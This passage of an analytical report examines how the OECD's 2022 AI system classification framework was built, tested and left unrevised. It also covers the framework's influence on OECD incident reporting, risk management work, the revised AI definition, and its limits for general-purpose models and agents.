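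The OECD also concluded that people agree more about specific applications than about general ones. For each system, it rated agreement on 24 questions as high, medium or low. The recommendation engine had four high ratings and the voice assistant seven, while the five more specific systems each had between ten and fourteen. These ratings support the conclusion, as does CSET's finding that answers varied more when a description lacked a specific use. But credit scoring and AlphaGo Zero, the OECD's two examples of specific systems, each had eight low ratings, as many as the recommendation engine.

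The number of respondents per system ranged from 7 to 51, which makes some of these ratings unreliable. For a question with two answers, agreement above 66 percent counted as medium and above 75 percent as high. Seven people answering by coin toss would reach at least medium agreement 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for 51 people. C-CORE, which looks for icebergs in satellite images, had seven respondents. It tied for the most high-agreement ratings in the OECD's survey, but it was one of the two systems on which people agreed least in CSET's experiment.

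### How criteria came to be in brackets

In the 2022 framework, the OECD put 13 of the 37 criteria in curly brackets, with the words "where objective and consistent information is available". It explains that where answers to a question were inconsistent, it assumed the question required in-depth knowledge of the application.

The survey can explain only a few of these marks. Seven of the 13 criteria were already optional in the consultation draft, before anyone had filled in the form. Four more were new in the final text and have no published results. The OECD had treated the other two, the structure of the data (60 percent agreement) and the potential to displace workers (64 percent), as standard before bracketing them. The survey may also help explain why effects on well-being, effects on critical functions and the business model became standard, since agreement on them ranged from 68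 to 76 percent.

The OECD also did not apply the rule evenly. It bracketed the question of whether a model is generative or discriminative (whether it produces new content or sorts what it is given), although 80 percent agreed on the answer. That decision is defensible, since 31 percent were uncertain or left the question blank, the highest share for any question. Agreement on autonomy and model building was 56 percent each, but the OECD did not bracket them, probably because a framework for AI policy could hardly make autonomy optional.

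The assumption behind the brackets may not always hold, because people may disagree when a question is unclear as well as when they lack information. The most common criticism in comments from CSET's respondents was that the definitions were unclear. CSET's memo gave examples that more information would not settle. A self-driving public shuttle could belong to transport or to public administration, and a hiring tool at a shop could belong to retail or to administrative services. The OECD reworded several questions after the survey, but neither test covered the new wording.

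### Whether a credit score is critical

Experts also disagreed about whether the credit-scoring system performs a critical activity. CSET's experts, who included members of the OECD's network, judged that it does not. The OECD classified it as critical in the 2022 framework and cited the availability of financial services as the reason in the launch slides. More of CSET's respondents called the system critical than not, but too few did for the answer to count as consistent. The 26 people who classified it in the OECD's survey were also split, and their agreement on this question was rated low.

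Part of the disagreement comes from the question, because CSET asked only about what the system does, whereas the OECD also counts its sector and includes finance in its list of sectors. The definition is also very wide. CSET had warned in its memo that the concept was "too broad to be useful" because it covered almost any economic or social service, but the OECD kept it.

The OECD's consultation draft included a risk assessment, later abandoned, in which this one answer could have decided whether a credit-scoring tool counted as low-risk. The result would therefore have depended on which experts filled in the form.

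### What became of the labels for autonomy

One of Aiken's main findings is that people classify autonomy better when the levels have descriptive names, such as "action", "decision" and "perception", than when they are high, medium and low. The evidence is thin. Frameworks B and C differed only in these names, but people using C agreed on the autonomy of just two of eight systems, and C's lead over B came mainly from the question on impact, which was the same in both. CSET was more cautious in its summary for the OECD's website, where it wrote of "some evidence".

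The OECD took up the idea only in part. The final framework keeps four levels, from no autonomy to high, and adds a second name for each ("human support", "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop") that describes what the person does instead of what the machine does. These names were already in the OECD's slides of June 2021, after the experiment but before Aiken's brief came out, and the OECD credits the scale to aviation research. The extra names probably do not help. In the consultation survey, agreement on a separate question about the degree of human involvement was 58 percent, only two points higher than on autonomy.

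The levels had also changed in meaning. In Framework D, a system with medium autonomy makes a recommendation and a person acts on it. In the final framework, such a system acts by itself unless a person vetoes it, and one with low autonomy acts only if a person agrees. The June 2021 slides have the new names, but they still rate a hiring tool as medium because it "provides recommendation for human decision execution".

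The credit-scoring tool's autonomy is low in the 2022 framework but medium, or "human on-the-loop", in the slides that the OECD showed at the launch. By the published definition, medium would mean that the bank's software acts on its own recommendation unless an employee steps in.

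## What was done with the framework after publication

The 2022 framework ends with three next steps. The expert group would refine the criteria by classifying real AI systems, build a common way of reporting AI incidents, and develop a method for assessing risk. Wyckoff (2022) repeated all three in *OECD work to operationalise trustworthy AI*, a month after the framework was published. Three years later the OECD had an incident reporting framework, but its work on risk had produced something different from the method it had promised, and the criteria had apparently not changed.

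### How the group broke up

In early 2022 CDEP turned the expert group on national policies into a formal body, the Working Party on AI Governance, and the remaining expert groups began to contribute their work to the OECD through it. According to the OECD, the working party's members are mostly national officials responsible for AI policy. Wyckoff listed three groups that supported it in March 2022: the Expert Group on AI Classification & Risk, a group on tools and accountability, and the task force on AI compute.

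The classification group did not last long under its new name. In informal workshops between July and October 2022, its members discussed how to define an AI incident. The Secretariat presented a preliminary definition to the working party in November, and the OECD formally set up a separate Expert Group on AI Incidents in January 2023. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) refers to the "former" classification group.

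The work on risk went to a new Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability. Two of its three co-chairs, Nozha Boujemaa and Andrea Renda, had co-chaired the group on tools and accountability, which finished in early 2023, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability*. The third, Sebastian Hallensleben, had helped to write the classification framework. The new group's name and co-chairs suggest that the OECD merged what was left of the two older groups.

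Marko Grobelnik, who had co-chaired the classification group from the start, became a co-chair of the incidents group. So did Irina Orssich of the European Commission and Elham Tabassi of NIST, both of whom the OECD had thanked for contributing to the framework. Much of the expertise therefore carried over, but the incidents group worked on definitions, reporting and a database, while the risk group compared standards for managing risk. Neither new group was responsible for maintaining the classification, which is probably the main reason the first of the three steps achieved so little.

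### The unrevised criteria

The expert group planned to classify more real systems and to find measures for the most subjective criteria, such as effects on human rights and well-being. It expected a trade-off, because an accurate assessment may need detailed information that an ordinary user does not have. The OECD also wrote that the framework might need regular review as technology and law changed.

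The framework does not appear to have been revised. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) still describe five dimensions and 37 criteria, with the same number of criteria under each dimension as in 2022. In August 2026 the OECD still presented the 2022 text on the framework's web page, along with the launch recording and slides, and mentioned no revision. The mistakes in the framework's sample classification of a credit-scoring tool have presumably not been corrected.

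### Reporting incidents

The OECD delivered most fully on incident reporting. It began with terminology, publishing a survey in October 2023 of how existing laws and standards define incidents (OECD, 2023). Perset and Aranda then proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They defined an AI hazard as an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to such harm.

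These definitions draw on the definition of a serious incident in the proposed EU AI Act and take little from the classification framework, which Perset and Aranda mention for its account of the AI lifecycle. The reporting framework of March 2025 draws on the classification framework much more. Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the classification framework, the independent AI Incidents Database, an OECD portal on product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents in news reports. They sorted the criteria under eight dimensions, five of which came from the classification framework, and chose 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 filled gaps.

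| Dimension | Criteria in the 2022 framework | Possible criteria for incident reports | Criteria chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Planet | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Economic Context | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Data and Input | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| AI Model | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| Task and Output | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Incident metadata | – | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | – | 17 | 4 |
| Other information | – | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 88 | 29 |

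Of the 29 criteria, 13 fall under the five dimensions taken from the framework, and all 13 are optional. The seven mandatory criteria are the incident's title, its description, the AI system's part in it, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, the severity of the harm and the type of harm. Someone who reports that a credit-scoring tool unfairly turned down applicants from one ethnic group would have to give the type and severity of the harm, but could leave out the industry, the task and how much say a bank employee had in the decisions.

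The technical questions were cut the most. Nine criteria on data became one, which covers whether and how the incident was linked to the system's training data. This makes sense because a customer reporting an incident is unlikely to know how a dataset is structured or who owns it. But the new question may be harder to answer than the old ones, since tracing a harm to training data can take a full investigation.

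Some of the original answers are almost unchanged. The four levels of autonomy keep both sets of names, and the four levels of deployment still run from pilot to widespread. Perset and colleagues also made content generation a separate task. In 2022 the OECD had treated it as an example of a system that combines several tasks, which was already an awkward way to describe a language model.

TUAC had no member in the classification group, but it gave input on the reporting framework, which lists trade unions among affected stakeholders.

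The reporting framework is meant to complement national reporting rules, and Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it. They also wanted the OECD to align its own Incidents Monitor with the framework and to open the Monitor to reports from the public. At that point, their summary of the Monitor's contents covered harm, severity, industry and the people affected, but not data, models or autonomy.

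### From rating risk to managing it

The OECD's plans for assessing risk changed more. In 2022 it expected to produce an "actionable AI system risk methodology" that built on the classification. The group would examine which criteria helped distinguish systems with clearly different levels of risk, then calibrate those criteria with evidence from recorded incidents. The OECD listed three typical criteria: how serious and likely the harm is, how many people it affects, and how much choice they have. This method could have been an evidence-based replacement for the abandoned scoring system.

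The direction of the work had begun to shift by March 2022, when Wyckoff's slides set out a sequence for each stage of an AI system's life: define the relevant principles and people, assess the risks, mitigate them, monitor the results, and assure others through audits or certificates. The OECD's *Advancing accountability in AI*, published on 23 February 2023, has four steps: define, assess, treat and govern. In its summary of the report, the OECD lists the classification framework among the report's sources, but it derives the four steps from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO 31000 and its own guidance on responsible business. An organisation follows the steps through the system's lifecycle, and they are not arranged by the framework's dimensions.

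The promised method would have let an official compare a credit-scoring tool with other systems and judge whether it belonged in a high-risk group. The published method gives a bank a procedure for dealing with the tool's risks, but no common scale for rating them. It does cover mitigation and corporate governance, which the classification framework leaves out.

The OECD changed course because the EU, NIST and several standards bodies were by then working on their own approaches to risk, and it feared that incompatible frameworks would make trustworthy AI more complex and costly to achieve. Its Risk & Accountability group planned to map the existing standards, compare their terms, turn the results into good practice for companies, study certification schemes and build an online tool for comparing frameworks. The plan did not include classifying AI systems by risk. The group's work later contributed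 to the OECD's due diligence guidance for companies, which reuses the 2023 steps.

### Use outside the OECD

There is little evidence that organisations outside the OECD have applied the framework's dimensions or criteria in their own work, which is a stricter test of adoption than citing it.

The strongest claim of use is in the 2022 framework, where the OECD wrote that two British health bodies "are using and adapting" it to help sort technologies for assessment. They are the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates whether health technologies work and are worth their cost. The OECD also sketched what a version for health could cover, including patients, clinical records, trial data and a plan for managing changes to a system after deployment.

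The OECD was describing work in progress in early 2022, and it did not specify which criteria the two bodies used or whether any assessment depended on them. Its account is reasonable evidence of an early trial but does not establish lasting adoption.

In its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, NIST adapted the OECD framework's five dimensions for a diagram of the AI lifecycle and gave more prominence to testing. This adaptation did not involve classifying systems with the 37 criteria. According to Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, NIST also built on the OECD's definition of an AI system. In February 2023, the OECD used NIST's work for its own four steps.

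The OECD intended inventories of AI systems to be one of the framework's main uses. It wrote in 2022 that several jurisdictions were building them, but gave no example of one that used the framework's criteria. The best-documented user of the framework is therefore the OECD itself, in its work on incidents.

### The new definition of an AI system

The OECD's definition of AI has spread much further than its classification framework. Cavello and colleagues trace almost all legal definitions of AI to four families, one of which begins with the OECD's 2019 Recommendation. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD definition, and Colorado's AI Act draws on the revised version.

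Member countries approved that revision in November 2023, and the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it the following March. Under the revised definition, an AI system infers from its input how to generate "outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The word "decisions" had always been in the official definition, since the classification group had dropped it only from its own text.

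The OECD deals separately with human responsibility, which seems to have been the group's concern. *What is AI?*, an OECD blog post about the revision, states that responsibility for a system's harmful effects "ultimately rests with humans", and the OECD deliberately left the matter out of the definition. This seems the better solution, because an official can say that a bank's software decides to refuse a loan without implying that the bank is no longer responsible.

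Governments also added "content", which covers the output of generative AI, and removed the requirement that humans define a system's objectives. Objectives may now be implicit, as when a language model learns patterns of behaviour from its training data. The new text also mentions that systems differ in how far they adapt after deployment. The framework's definition no longer matches the official one, but the revision did not make the form obsolete, because the framework already had criteria for generative models and for models that evolve in use.

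### General-purpose models and agents

The main criticism of the framework is that a form designed for specific applications does not suit models that can do many things. The OECD (2022) partly conceded this at the launch, when it described the framework as "most relevant to classifying specific AI applications". The confused answers for GPT-3 and the lower agreement on general systems in the consultation survey also support this criticism.

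Later work on general-purpose AI helps to explain the difficulty. Because companies can deploy these models in many fields, the harms can differ widely in form, setting and the people affected, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). New abilities may also emerge after release. Cavello and colleagues compare the move to general-purpose AI to the difference between a calculator and a general-purpose computer. They say developers find it harder to foresee how people will use the product, and more parties influence how it performs.

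The OECD's approach, as with GPT-3, is to classify each application separately. This works less well when the underlying model has a flaw, because the flaw could affect hundreds of applications and an official would have to compare their forms to notice the pattern.

The OECD also allows partial classification before deployment. It distinguishes AI "in the lab" from AI "in the field", and three dimensions apply in the lab: Data and Input, AI Model, and Task and Output. An official could use these to describe a general-purpose model on its own. But these dimensions include most of the questions for which information is hard to find, including the three criteria the OECD suggests as signs of generality. Even if the answers showed that a model was general, the framework has no separate questions for such models.

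EU lawmakers took a different approach, using thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, as Cavello and colleagues describe. A threshold can identify a powerful model before anyone knows how people will use it, but it doesn't show who might be harmed. The framework has a criterion for dataset size but none for computing power.

Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, raise a further difficulty. An agent may need approval to make a payment but not to send an email, so a single level of autonomy describes it badly. The OECD's later work on incidents handles this better. Perset and Aranda count harm from interactions between AI systems, including agentic ones, as a possible incident. The 2025 reporting framework has a question about such interactions and another about a system's "maximum autonomy level". Both questions would fit easily into the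 classification framework, whose nearest equivalents are still the 2022 criteria on autonomy and on systems that combine several models or tasks.
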